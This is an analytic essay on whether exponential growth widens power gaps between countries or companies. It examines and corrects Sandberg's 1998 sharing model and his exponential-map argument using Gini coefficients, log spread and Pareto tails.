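# How exponential growth changes the distribution of power between groups

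## Capability, power and ways to measure inequality between groups

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a fixed fraction of itself each year, as savings do at compound interest. Many sources of a country's or company's strength have grown roughly this way for decades. National economies have doubled about every 30 years in recent history, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom put the doubling time of scientific knowledge since the Second World War at 10 to 20 years, and that of processor speed at about 18 months. Because groups start with different levels of capability, if everyone's capability compounds, it matters whether the stronger groups pull further ahead and whether this gives them power over the weaker ones.

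In February 1998, Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a favourite rule of thumb on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to extend human abilities through technology: "exponential change makes differences grow exponentially" (Sandberg 1998, *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*). He was replying to Hughes (1998), who in *Singularity or Holocaust?* had passed on another member's prediction that only some of the rich and powerful would survive a technological singularity, a hypothetical period of extremely fast technical change. In his example, a person with good intelligence amplification can earn enough to buy better and better equipment, while a slightly less bright neighbour also improves but falls further and further behind. Sandberg expected the same of economies, sketched equations for it, and concluded that even a fairly narrow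 distribution of power would broaden and develop a tail.

Sandberg did not present this as settled economics. The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day (1998) under the same title, urging people to adapt standard growth models "rather than just making up functional forms". Sandberg agreed and called himself an amateur in the area. Policy researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have since taken up the question. They ask when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) becomes lasting economic dominance, and when rivals erode that lead by investing and imitating.

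### Groups, capability and power

A group here is any actor whose capability one can count as a single quantity, such as a country, a company or an alliance. The result depends on where one draws the boundary. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but the United States and its allies together produce more than half, by Forethought's count. Witham (1998), in another reply to Sandberg, made a similar point about computers. Most computing power had ended up in cheap machines, whose owners each had little of it but together had more than any single rich owner. This happened even though one might expect the owners of the most computing power to earn the most, buy more and end up with nearly all of it.

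Capability means what a group can produce or do, measured on a stated scale, such as output in dollars or computing power in operations per second. According to a codebook from the Korbel School at the University of Denver, the two most popular measures for states in quantitative research are economic size and the Composite Index of National Capability. The index comes from the Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that combines six indicators for each state and covers 1816 to 2022.

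Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defined power as the chance to realise one's will even against the resistance of others. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Who Rules America, a website on the study of power, gives both definitions. Both involve a second party, so a group's power depends on its capability relative to that of other groups, not on its capability alone. Sandberg grouped power with know-how when he wrote of the distribution of "power/knowhow/extropy/whatever" (extropy was the transhumanists' word for a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve). Unlike power over others, know-how can rise for everybody at once, and a wider distribution of know-how does not by itself establish a wider distribution of power.

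### Two readings of proportional growth

"Growth in proportion to capability" can mean that the yearly increase is proportional to capability. A group with a capability of 100 then adds 3 units in a year and a group with 200 adds 6, so both grow at 3%. This is exponential growth. The phrase can also mean that the growth rate is proportional to capability. If the group with 100 grows at 3%, the group with 200 grows at 6% and adds 12 units. A group's growth rate then rises as its capability increases, and the growth curve is a hyperbola.

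Writers confuse exponential growth with faster-than-exponential growth because "growth rate" can mean units per year or per cent per year. Bostrom described "exponential growth, the growth-rate being proportional to the size already obtained", which is correct only if the rate is measured in units per year. The equations in Sandberg's post describe groups that grow exponentially, but he also asked who would be able to afford the scientists and engineers "who will make growth even faster", a remark about a percentage rate that rises with wealth.

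One formula covers both cases. In a later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg discusses the equation

X′ = gX^φ

where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its increase per unit of time, g a constant and φ (phi) an exponent. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ−1). If φ is 1, X drops out of that expression, the rate is simply g, and growth is exponential. If φ is 2, the rate is gX, which is the second reading. For every φ above 1 the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg takes such a date as a sign that factors outside the model will become important near it, and sees no reason to discard the model for the period before.

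The economist Michael Kremer applied the second reading to the world economy in 1993, claiming that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the Neolithic Revolution until the 20th century. The essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines this claim. A commenter on the essay estimated that the growth rate since 10,000 BCE had risen roughly as size to the power 0.55, which is less than proportionally but would still send the curve to infinity in finite time. Such curves can be badly wrong outside the data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated one for world population to an infinite value on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen, according to an article by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

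### Absolute gaps and ratios

Suppose two groups start with capabilities of 1 and 2, and both grow by 3% a year for 100 years. Each group's capability grows by a factor of 1.03^100, or about 19.2. The absolute gap (the larger capability minus the smaller) grows from 1 to about 19. The ratio (the larger divided by the smaller) stays at 2, and the larger group's share of the combined total stays at two thirds. The table compares this with the second reading, where the growth rate is fixed at 3% per unit of capability, so the groups start out growing at 3% and 6% a year.

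| Growth rule | Year | Smaller group | Larger group | Absolute gap | Ratio | Larger group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 3% a year for both | 50 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3% a year for both | 100 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 19.2 | 2 | 67% |
| Rate proportional to size | 10 | 1.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Rate proportional to size | 15 | 1.8 | 20 | 18.2 | 11 | 92% |

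The third and fifth rows have nearly the same absolute gap, but the smaller group has half the larger group's capability in one row and an eleventh in the other.

If every group grows at the same constant rate g, then Y(t) = Y(0)·exp(gt) for each of them. The factor exp(gt) multiplies the difference between any two groups but cancels out of their ratio. Equal exponential growth therefore rescales a distribution without changing its shape. Forethought gives the example that if American output is 8 times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will always be 8 times as large.

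Sandberg's rule of thumb holds for absolute gaps, but it holds for ratios only if the growth rates differ, and a small difference is enough. If the larger group in the example grew at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%, the ratio would rise from 2 to about 5.3 over the century.

Economists face the same choice when they measure incomes. Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, describes two rival axioms. Relative measures assume scale invariance, which means that inequality does not change when all incomes are multiplied by the same number. Absolute measures assume translation invariance, which means that inequality does not change when everyone receives the same additional sum. He asked 460 students whether incomes of (1, 2, 3) or (2, 4, 6) were more unequal, and 56% chose the second, although the ratios between incomes are the same in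 both. The students were not a random sample, as he says, but experiments in several countries have also found that between 40% and 60% of participants think about inequality in absolute terms.

Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp, in *Global Inequality*, illustrate why relative and absolute measures of inequality are each unsatisfactory. If all incomes double, the richest person can buy two yachts instead of one, and the poorest can buy two chickens instead of one. A relative measure does not change, but many people would say that inequality has risen. If everybody receives an extra million dollars a year, an absolute measure does not change, although the poorest are now millionaires.

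Choosing between a relative and an absolute measure of inequality can reverse a finding. Between 1988 and 2008, the relative Gini coefficient of world incomes fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, while Ravallion's absolute version, which he set to the same starting value, rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Across national surveys, growth in mean income had a correlation of only 0.18 with growth in relative inequality, but 0.90 with growth in absolute inequality. The higher correlation follows almost directly from the definition, since the absolute Gini is the relative Gini multiplied by the mean. Absolute gaps should widen in almost any population whose incomes are growing, so a widening gap is weak evidence that the highest incomes are growing faster than the rest.

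Power depends on relative capability, so ratios and shares are a more natural starting point for measuring it than absolute gaps. Absolute gaps may still matter where a fixed amount of capability is enough to obtain something decisive, such as a particular weapon.

### Describing a whole distribution

A single ratio cannot describe the distribution among more than two groups. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between all pairs (counting each group's zero difference from itself), divided by the mean. It is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large population has everything. The coefficient for global income fell from 0.739 in 1975 to 0.631 in 2010, according to figures that Niño-Zarazúa and his co-authors summarised for VoxEU, an economics website; their data differ from Ravallion's. The groups at 1 and 2 have a Gini of about 0.17 both before and after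 their century of growth. With only two groups, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5. This matters when comparing inequality among a few companies with inequality among 200 countries.

Log spread is the standard deviation of the logarithm of capability across groups. If every group grows exponentially at the same rate g for a time t, the logarithm of each group's capability rises by gt, so the log spread does not change. A log spread of 0.1 means that groups typically differ from the middle by about 10%, while a log spread of 1 means that they typically differ by a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

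Neither number describes the extreme top well, because that depends on the shape of the upper tail. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In a Pareto distribution, the probability of exceeding a level y falls as y^(−ζ), where ζ (zeta) is the tail exponent. If ζ is 1, exceeding a level ten times as high is a tenth as likely; if ζ is 2, it is a hundredth as likely. Both distributions have heavy tails, meaning the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The following table gives the chance that a randomly chosen group exceeds the median group by a factor of 10 or 100.

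| Distribution | More than 10 times the median | More than 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|
| x·exp(−x) | 1 in 1.1 million | practically never |
| Exponential | 1 in 1,000 | practically never |
| Lognormal, log spread 1 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Pareto, tail exponent 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pareto, tail exponent 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |

The first row is Sandberg's guess at the distribution of power in 1998. It is skewed to the right, as he noted, but its tail is not heavy, so a heavy tail would have to come from the growth process.

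The tail exponent also determines the share held by the top. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the top 1% has 10% of the total. With an exponent of 1.5 it has about 22%, and with 1.1 about 66%. These figures describe large populations. The top 1% of the world's countries is two countries, and a handful of AI developers is too few to estimate a tail exponent from.

### The effect of the scale

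All these measures require a choice of unit. If five groups have 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of computing power, the largest has 90% of the total in raw units and the Gini is 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.8 for five groups. The same groups score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an index that rises by one point for each tenfold increase, and none appears to dominate. If all five then multiply their computing power by ten, every index score rises by one point, so the gaps between scores stay the same while the gaps in raw units grow tenfold.

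An index of this sort often has an arbitrary zero as well. Scoring the five groups from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 lowers the Gini of the scores from 0.40 to 0.27, although the groups themselves have not changed. Ratios, shares and Gini coefficients are therefore meaningful only for measures with a true zero, such as dollars or operations per second, and not for the many test scores that lack one.

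The scale used to measure capability also affects how fast it appears to change. Sandberg's survey includes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt, while its apparent level, and possibly its effect on the world, follows the exponential of that line. Steady progress on the first scale then appears as a sudden surge on the second. Neither scale is correct in general. A logarithmic index is the better guide to a group's capability if each tenfold increase in computing power adds only one more equal step to what the group can accomplish. If accomplishments rise in proportion to computing power, the raw units are a better guide.

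## Sandberg's 1998 model of growth with sharing

The groups in the examples above grow independently, but real groups also benefit from each other's growth. Sandberg listed several ways this happens in the post that contains his rule of thumb. Researchers publish the results of expensive work in journals and on the internet, where others can use them to skip ahead. Technology spreads, and rich groups give some of their surplus to others, willingly or not. Sandberg asked whether these forces are strong enough to keep the differences between groups finite. He doubted it, and sketched equations to examine the question.

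### The equation and its constants

For N groups with capabilities Y_1 to Y_N, Sandberg proposed

Y_n′ = kY_n + l(ΣY_i − NmY_n)

where Y_n′ is the yearly increase in the capability of group n and ΣY_i is the total capability of all groups. He appended a short MATLAB program for experimenting with the equation, and its comments give names to the constants: k is the rate of advance, l is technology diffusion and m is the cost of sharing.

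The term kY_n is the group's own growth. If l is zero, nobody shares anything and every group grows exponentially at the same rate k.

The rest of the equation describes sharing. Each year, every group delivers to each of the N groups an amount equal to l times its own capability. Group n therefore receives lΣY_i, the same amount as every other group. It also gives up lNmY_n, which is proportional to its own capability. Since it delivers lNY_n in total, m is the amount a group gives up per unit delivered.

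If m is 1, the giver loses as much as the receiver gains, as with a gift of money, and sharing works like a flat tax on capability whose proceeds are divided equally. If m is 0.1, a group loses a tenth of a unit for each unit it delivers, as when engineers take time off from their own projects to train others. If m is 0, a group can share copies without losing anything. Sandberg's example was broadcasting something on the internet.

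The total ΣY_i includes group n itself, so each group also "shares" with itself. Excluding each group's own term from the total would lower every group's growth rate by l, which matters little when there are many groups.

### Sandberg's conclusions

Sandberg subtracted the equation for one group from the equation for another. Both contain the same lΣY_i, which cancels, and what remains is

(Y_i − Y_j)′ = (k − lmN)(Y_i − Y_j)

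The absolute gap between any two groups therefore changes exponentially at the rate k − lmN, so it shrinks only if lmN is larger than k. Sandberg concluded that if m is low or zero, differences will grow however much the advantaged help the disadvantaged: "just helping others wont bridge the gap, you need to slow down yourself".

He thought that the constant m was falling in an information society, that k was already fairly high, and that l had evidently been too low in the past to reduce differences. The number of players N might be rising, which he found somewhat hopeful because more players would average out more of the differences. Overall, he expected differences to grow in any period of fast, self-supporting change. He also concluded that redistribution, the traditional way of reducing differences, fails when sharing becomes cheaper.

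The post contains a mistake about free sharing. Sandberg first wrote that if m is zero, the differences between groups remain but do not grow. Under his equation for the gap, which comes next, they grow at the rate k in that case, and he then said that they grow when m is "low or zero". At m = 0, the gap grows exactly as fast as it would without sharing.

### What happens to the ratios

Sandberg's calculation concerns absolute gaps. To find out what happens to the ratios, one also needs the growth of the total. Adding up the equations for all N groups gives

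(ΣY_i)′ = [k + lN(1 − m)]ΣY_i

The average grows at the same rate as the total. A group's distance from the average grows at k − lmN, like any other gap. The relative distance, which is the distance divided by the average, changes at the difference between these two rates:

(k − lmN) − [k + lN(1 − m)] = −lN

Both k and m have dropped out, so each group's relative distance from the average shrinks at the rate lN, however fast the groups grow and however much they lose by sharing. lN is a mixing rate (q), the fraction of that distance a group closes each year.

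If A is the average at the start, the full solution is

Y_n(t) = A·exp([k + lN(1 − m)]t) + [Y_n(0) − A]·exp([k − lmN]t)

The first part is the same for every group, so the second part contains all the differences between groups. The first part outgrows the second whenever l is above zero. Gaps between groups can therefore widen without limit while all the ratios tend to 1.

Suppose there are ten groups, one with a capability of 2 and nine with a capability of 1, and that k = 0.05, l = 0.002 and m = 0.1. The rates are as follows.

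| Quantity | Rate of change | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | k − lmN | +4.8% a year |
| Total and average | k + lN(1 − m) | +6.8% a year |
| Relative distance from the average | −lN | −2% a year |

After 50 years the leader has a capability of about 42.9 and each of the others about 31.9. The gap has grown from 1 to 11, but the ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.35 and the leader's share of the total from 18% to 13%. The standard deviation of capability has risen from 0.3 to 3.3, while the standard deviation of its logarithm has fallen from 0.21 to 0.09.

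The growth rates at the start explain how both can happen. The leader grows at 5.9% a year and the others at 7%, because everybody receives the same amount from the pool and this amount is a larger fraction of a small capability than of a large one. But the leader still adds more units, since 5.9% of 2 is 0.118 and 7% of 1 is only 0.07.

Sandberg expected these dynamics to broaden the distribution of power. Under the equation, the distribution of capability broadens in absolute terms but narrows in relative terms. Something else must therefore broaden the distribution of relative capability, and most of the case for a broadening distribution of power depends on it. Sandberg's exponential map, which he introduced in the next sentences of his post, assumes that groups grow at different rates and share nothing.

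### Does redistribution fail when sharing is cheap?

The table below shows the same ten groups after 50 years, with different costs of sharing.

| Cost of sharing | Leader | Each other group | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing (l = 0) | 24.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 2.00 |
| m = 0 | 47.4 | 35.2 | 12.2 | 1.35 |
| m = 0.1 | 42.9 | 31.9 | 11.0 | 1.35 |
| m = 1 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 1.35 |
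| m = 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

Raising m, the number of units a group gives up for each unit it delivers, narrows the absolute gap, as Sandberg found, but it also reduces every group's capability. To stop the gap from growing, m would have to be 2.5, and all ten groups would then end up with far less than if they had never shared. Free sharing leaves the gap at 12.2, the same as with no sharing, but nearly triples the capability of the weaker groups.

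Free sharing gives every group, including the leader, the same additional amount, which lowers relative but not absolute inequality. The cost of sharing is the only part of the model that takes more from stronger groups, so only it can reduce an absolute gap. Sandberg's claim that redistribution fails when the cost of sharing falls is therefore correct for absolute gaps but wrong for ratios.

The result for absolute gaps also depends on the questionable assumption that a leader learns as much from the pool as a follower does. A group that is ahead in everything has little to copy. If the leader learned nothing from the pool, free sharing would reduce the absolute gap too, since the followers would still learn from it.

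The table holds l fixed while m changes, but Sandberg noted that sharing is more likely when it takes less capability, which is a reason to doubt that l would stay fixed. If groups always devote the same fraction b of their capability to sharing, then lNm equals b, and the mixing rate lN equals b/m. In the example b is 0.2%. Halving m from 0.1 to 0.05 would double the mixing rate from 2% to 4% a year, and the absolute gap would still grow at k − b, or 4.8% a year. On this assumption, lowering m brings the groups together faster in relative terms without making the absolute gap grow faster.

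Sandberg was less pessimistic about diffusion in a post of April 1998, where he observed that the telephone took several decades to become ubiquitous, while the mobile phone became common in a few years. He concluded that a real gulf between haves and have-nots was unlikely "unless other factors create it". In terms of his equation, he was claiming that l is rising.

### The number of groups

Sandberg hoped that more players would even out the differences, and in the equation they do, because the mixing rate is l times N. But this assumes that l stays the same as new groups arrive. With 200 groups instead of ten and the other constants unchanged, the mixing rate in the example would be 40% a year, relative distances would halve in less than two years, and the total would grow at 41% a year.

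Redrawing boundaries has the same effect. If every country in the model split in half, N and the mixing rate would both double, although nobody would have learned anything new.

Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, avoid this problem. The two physicists model the wealth of individuals who trade with one another and whose investments do well or badly at random. In the simplest version, everybody trades with everybody else at the rate J/N, where J is a constant and N is the population size, so people in a larger population trade less with each partner. They need this scaling for the model to make sense in a very large population.

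Without the random investment returns, Bouchaud and Mézard's equation is Sandberg's with m = 1 and lN = J. A person's wealth divided by the average, w, then follows w′ = J(1 − w). Sandberg's equation gives the same expression for every m, with lN in place of J. Under Bouchaud and Mézard's scaling, the mixing rate is J, which doesn't depend on the number of groups. New players then help only if they add to the total amount of sharing, not if existing groups divide the same effort among more partners.

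Bouchaud and Mézard also give a reason for choosing this kind of equation, which is that the unit of money is arbitrary, so the equation should still hold if we multiply everybody's wealth by the same number. Growth and exchange in proportion to wealth satisfy this condition, and so do the terms in Sandberg's equation. This partly answers Hanson's objection to made-up functional forms, because it narrows the choice of equations, but it does not show that countries or companies share capability in this way.

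### When a leader loses by sharing

Sharing adds l(ΣY_i − NmY_n) to the yearly growth of group n. A group therefore loses by sharing when its capability, Y_n, exceeds 1/m times the average. This threshold is ten times the average if m is 0.1 and twice the average if m is 0.5. If m is 1, every group above the average loses.

Sandberg gave a different condition in his post, that the haves profit as long as ΣY_i is larger than mY_n. This leaves out the N in his own equation. Since the total includes the leader, mY_n can exceed ΣY_i only if m is above 1, so by this condition a leader would almost never lose. With the N restored, a leader among 200 groups, with m at 0.1, loses by sharing once it holds more than 5% of all capability.

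Sandberg expected the leader to break contact once sharing became unprofitable, because that would take no resources, while removing the have-nots would take some. He pictured one part of humanity moving far ahead of the rest. The equation does not quite produce that outcome. For example, suppose one group starts at 9 and nine groups start at 1, with k = 0.05, l = 0.002 and m = 0.5. The leader starts at five times the average, and the threshold is twice the average, so it loses from sharing at first.

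If the leader keeps sharing, it at first falls behind the path it would have followed alone. After 69 years it has 20% less than it would have had alone, and it has come down to twice the average. It then starts to gain on that path, catches up after 139 years, and moves ahead. Its help has made the others more capable, and they now return more than it gives. This happens whenever m is below 1, because sharing then raises the growth of the total. Witham had made the same point without equations in his reply to Sandberg, where he called bringing the world up with you "a selfish act" that makes you grow faster.

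If the leader instead breaks contact at the start, convergence takes longer but still happens. The leader grows at 5% a year, while the other nine continue to share among themselves and grow at 5.9%. The leader's advantage shrinks from a ratio of 9 to about 2.6 after 139 years and disappears after about 244.

However, a leading group that wants power over others may stop sharing even when sharing would eventually make it more capable. After 139 years, the leader has the same capability either way, but it has 2.6 times as much as each of the others if it broke contact and only 1.3 times as much if it kept sharing.

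### Groups with different constants

Sandberg remarked in a later survey of growth models that their predictions may be less important than how the outcome changes with the assumptions. The most important assumption in his 1998 model is that all groups have the same k.

Suppose the leader's own growth rate is 6% and each of the nine others' is 5%, with l at 0.002 and m at 0.1 as before. Without sharing, the ratio would grow by about 1% a year for ever. With sharing, it settles at about 1.85 and all ten groups end up growing at the same rate, because the further the leader pulls ahead, the more the others receive in proportion to what they have. If the leader's advantage is five percentage points instead of one, the ratio settles at about 17.5 and the leader holds two thirds of the total.

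Sandberg asks whether the equalising forces can keep differences between groups finite. In this model, any amount of sharing among all groups keeps the ratios between them finite, though not necessarily small. The absolute gaps still grow without limit.

In October 2000, Sandberg worded the claim more carefully, writing that exponential growth "might also imply" an exponential growth of differences. He was now concerned with people who stay behind in an open knowledge economy because of their values, culture or passivity. He thought that redistributing money or rights would not help them, and that one would have to redistribute or raise ambition instead. One can read this as a difference in k. Sharing limits the effects of such a difference but does not remove the difference itself.

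The amount of sharing may also differ between pairs of groups. Sandberg suggested in 1998 that the constants within a cohesive group of leaders might differ from those between groups, and that cohesive groups could then diverge from each other. The equation gives this result in the extreme case where ten equal groups split into a club of eight and a club of two, and share only within their own club. With the constants of the first example, members of the large club grow at about 6.4% a year and members of the small club at about 5.4%. After 50 years, a member of the large club has 1.7 times the capability of a member of the small one, and the ratio continues to grow. Easy sharing among some groups can therefore widen the ratio between their capability and that of the groups they exclude.

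### A technological ceiling

Sandberg allowed that differences might shrink again if technology follows an S-shaped curve. The most advanced groups would then reach diminishing returns, he wrote. The constants k and l would decrease, "say like k0/(1+Y_n)", and differences would fall as all groups reached the same technological ceiling.

The formula he suggested does not have a ceiling. Without sharing it gives

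Y′ = k0·Y/(1 + Y)

While Y is small, growth is exponential at the rate k0. When Y is large, Y/(1 + Y) is close to 1, so the group adds about k0 units every year. Growth becomes linear but never stops. Returns begin to diminish around Y = 1, so the choice of unit affects the result, unlike in the original equation.

Under this rule the quantity Y + ln Y rises by exactly k0 each year for every group. The difference in Y + ln Y between two groups is therefore constant, and if one calls it C, the absolute gap is

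Y_1 − Y_2 = C − ln(Y_1/Y_2)

As both groups grow, the ratio tends to 1, its logarithm tends to zero and the gap keeps rising towards C. For groups that start at 2 and 1, C is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. With k0 at 0.05, the gap is 1.42 after 100 years and 1.66 after 1,000 years, by which time the ratio has fallen to 1.04.

Growth toward a true ceiling behaves as Sandberg described. His later survey includes the logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, in which K is an upper limit on what anyone can know. Let K be 100 and r be 0.0005, so that growth starts at nearly 5% a year. Two groups that start at 2 and 1 move apart at first, and after 85 years they are 17 units apart. The gap then shrinks because the leader slows down before the follower does, and after 200 years both are above 99 with a gap of about 0.2. The ratio of the leader to the follower falls throughout, even while the gap is growing.

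Sharing can also make Sandberg's conclusion hold without a ceiling. If l falls in the same way as k, as he proposed, the absolute gap eventually shrinks, but extremely slowly. With ten groups, m at 0.1, and starting values of 0.05 for k and 0.002 for l, the gap falls in the long run roughly as t^(−0.29). The time elapsed since the start must then grow about tenfold each time the gap halves.

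## The exponential map and the heavy tail

Sandberg concluded that the distribution of power would broaden and develop a tail, using a formula that leaves out sharing. He treated growth as roughly exponential, which he called an oversimplification, and wrote that a distribution f(x) at time 0 becomes f(exp(tx)) at time t. He guessed that the present distribution is x·exp(−x). His equation with sharing, from earlier in the same post, cannot explain why the distribution of relative capability would broaden, because it brings the ratios between groups closer to 1.

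The formula is wrong as written, but a corrected version supports Sandberg's conclusion. In that version, the heaviness of the tail depends on an assumption about growth rates that he did not discuss.

### Correcting the formula

Putting x·exp(−x) into Sandberg's formula gives exp(tx)·exp(−exp(tx)). At t = 0 this has the same value for every x, so it does not match his starting distribution. The area under the curve is 1/t, but a probability distribution must have an area of 1. Contrary to his description, the curve also narrows over time, since doubling t halves its width, and its upper tail is thinner than that of x·exp(−x).

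To correct it, suppose that each group has some quantity x, with density f(x), and that it reaches the capability y = exp(tx) at time t. The groups whose x lies in a narrow band of width dx end up in a band of width ty·dx. The same groups now occupy a band ty times as wide, so their density is lower by that factor. The value of x that leads to a given y is ln y / t, so the density of y is

f(ln y / t) / (ty)

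In *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou apply the same rule to electric currents through very thin insulating barriers. The current depends exponentially on properties such as the barrier's thickness, so small variations in thickness cause large differences in current. They call the exponential "a kind of 'fluctuation amplifier'".

At t = 0, exp(tx) equals 1 for every x, so all groups start with the same capability. This means x must be a growth rate that differs between groups and stays fixed over time, although Sandberg's wording suggests it is present capability. The distribution of capability then comes entirely from the distribution of growth rates.

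Multiplying exp(tx) by each group's present capability accounts for unequal starting points. If present capability and growth rates are unrelated, the square of the log spread at time t is the square of its starting value plus (st)², where s is the standard deviation of the growth rates. If present capability follows Sandberg's x·exp(−x) distribution, the log spread starts at 0.80. With s at 1 percentage point a year, it rises to 0.81 after 10 years, 1.28 after 100 and 2.15 after 200. With equal starting points, it would be 2 after 200 years, so initial differences add little to the spread in the long run.

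If weaker groups tend to grow faster, the spread in capability narrows at first and then widens. With a correlation of −0.5 between growth rates and the logarithm of present capability, the log spread falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after 40 years. It returns to 0.80 after 80 years and keeps rising, because the groups that caught up continue to grow faster and pull ahead.

### Normally distributed growth rates

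If growth rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then the logarithm of capability at time t also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation st. Capability is therefore lognormal, and the spread of its logarithm grows in proportion to time. The average growth rate does not affect relative inequality.

The Gini coefficient of a lognormal distribution is 2Φ(st/√2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If s is 1 percentage point, the Gini is about 0.06 after 10 years, 0.52 after 100 and 0.84 after 200. The Gini depends only on the product st, so if s were 10 percentage points, it would reach the same values after 1, 10 and 20 years.

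The chance that a group exceeds ten times the median capability is practically zero after 10 years, 1 in 94 after 100 years, and 1 in 8 after 200 years. After 200 years, the average is 7.4 times the median, and only 16% of groups are above average. The most common capability has fallen to less than 2% of the median.

A lognormal distribution formally has a heavy tail whatever its log spread, but when the spread is small, as it is after a single year, the tail begins too far out to have any practical effect. Romeo and colleagues treat lognormal distributions as narrow when the squared log spread is far below 1, and as very broad when it is far above 1. If s is 1 percentage point, the log spread reaches 1 after a century. The tail is always thinner than that of any Pareto distribution, and the average is always finite.

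### Exponentially distributed growth rates

Suppose instead that growth rates follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability that a rate exceeds x is exp(−bx). The average rate is then 1/b. A group's capability exceeds y if its growth rate exceeds ln y / t, so

P(Y exceeds y) = exp(−b·ln y / t) = y^(−b/t)

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent b/t. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman derives the general result that an exponential function of an exponentially distributed quantity follows a power law.

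The exponent falls over time, so the tail becomes heavier. If the average growth rate is 1% a year, b is 100. The exponent is 10 after 10 years, 2 after 50 and 1.1 after 91. With an exponent of 1.1, the top 20% hold about 86% of the total, the share Newman gives for wealth in the United States.

The average capability is b/(b − t), which becomes infinite at t = b, here after 100 years. Each group's capability is still finite, but the average of a sample never converges as the sample grows, because new groups keep appearing that are large enough to raise it considerably. Newman notes that in this case the share held by the top 1% approaches 100% as the population grows.

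### Sandberg's curve as a distribution of growth rates

One can also use x·exp(−x) as the distribution of growth rates instead of present capability. The probability of a rate above x is then (1 + x)·exp(−x), which gives

P(Y exceeds y) = y^(−1/t)·(1 + ln y / t)

The first factor is a Pareto tail with exponent 1/t. The second factor makes the tail slightly heavier because x·exp(−x) is the distribution of the sum of two independent exponential variables, so capability is the product of two independent Pareto variables.

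The average of x under this curve is 2, so if the average growth rate is 2% a year, one unit of x is 1% a year and one unit of t is 100 years. After 50 years, 1 group in 74 has more than ten times the median capability and 1 in 4,500 has more than a hundred times. After 100 years, 1 in 11 has more than ten times the median and 1 in 74 has more than a hundred times. If capability itself followed x·exp(−x), only 1 group in 1.1 million would exceed ten times the median, so under this interpretation of the units the distribution does develop the tail that Sandberg predicted.

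The average capability is 1/(1 − t)² for t below 1 and infinite from t = 1 on. After 90 years (t = 0.9), the average is 100 times the starting level, but the median is only about 4.5 times.

### Where the heavy tail comes from

Growth rates may instead have a maximum, x_max. No group's capability can then exceed exp(t·x_max) at time t. This limit rises exponentially, so the distribution still broadens, but it never has a heavy tail.

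The table below compares four distributions of growth rates. Each has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so their log spreads are identical at every date. The last column shows how far the top 1 in 200 groups are ahead of a group with the average growth rate after a century.

| Distribution of growth rates | Gini after 50 years | Gini after 100 years | Gini after 200 years | Lead of the top 1 in 200 after 100 years |
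|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all rates between two limits equally likely) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.71 | at least 5.6 times |
| Normal | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.84 | at least 13 times |
| x·exp(−x) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1 | at least 47 times |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | at least 74 times |

The entries of 1 are limits for a very large population, since the average is infinite. For the first 50 years, the choice of distribution has little effect on inequality. After that, inequality depends increasingly on how common very high growth rates are, which the standard deviation does not measure.

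The exponential map therefore broadens any distribution of unequal growth rates, but it produces a Pareto tail only if the growth rates have a roughly exponential tail. An exponential tail is hard to verify because it contains only the few fastest-growing groups. Sustained growth rates presumably also have a maximum, in which case a Pareto distribution can describe capability only up to a limit.

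An observed Pareto tail of capability would not show that growth rates are exponentially distributed, because a wrong assumption can still produce roughly the right power law. Miller's well-known explanation of word frequencies is an example. He imagined somebody typing at random, so that the number of possible words grows exponentially with their length while the frequency of each word falls exponentially. Together these give a power law of word frequencies close to the one in real texts. Miller's algebra is correct, but Newman plots the lengths of the words in *Moby Dick* and finds that their distribution is nowhere near exponential.

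### A finite number of groups

With a finite number of groups, the fastest-growing one eventually holds nearly everything, whatever the distribution of growth rates. The ratio of its holdings to the second fastest group's grows as exp(dt), where d is the difference between their growth rates. If d is half a percentage point per year, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.6 in 100 years and 7.4 in 400. One group will therefore come to dominate even without a heavy tail, including when growth rates have a firm maximum.

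How long it takes depends on the number of groups N. For normally distributed growth rates, the largest groups begin to dominate the total once the log spread st exceeds about

√(2 ln N)

which is 2.1 for 10 groups and 3.3 for 200. With s at 1 percentage point, this takes about 215 years for 10 groups and 326 years for 200.

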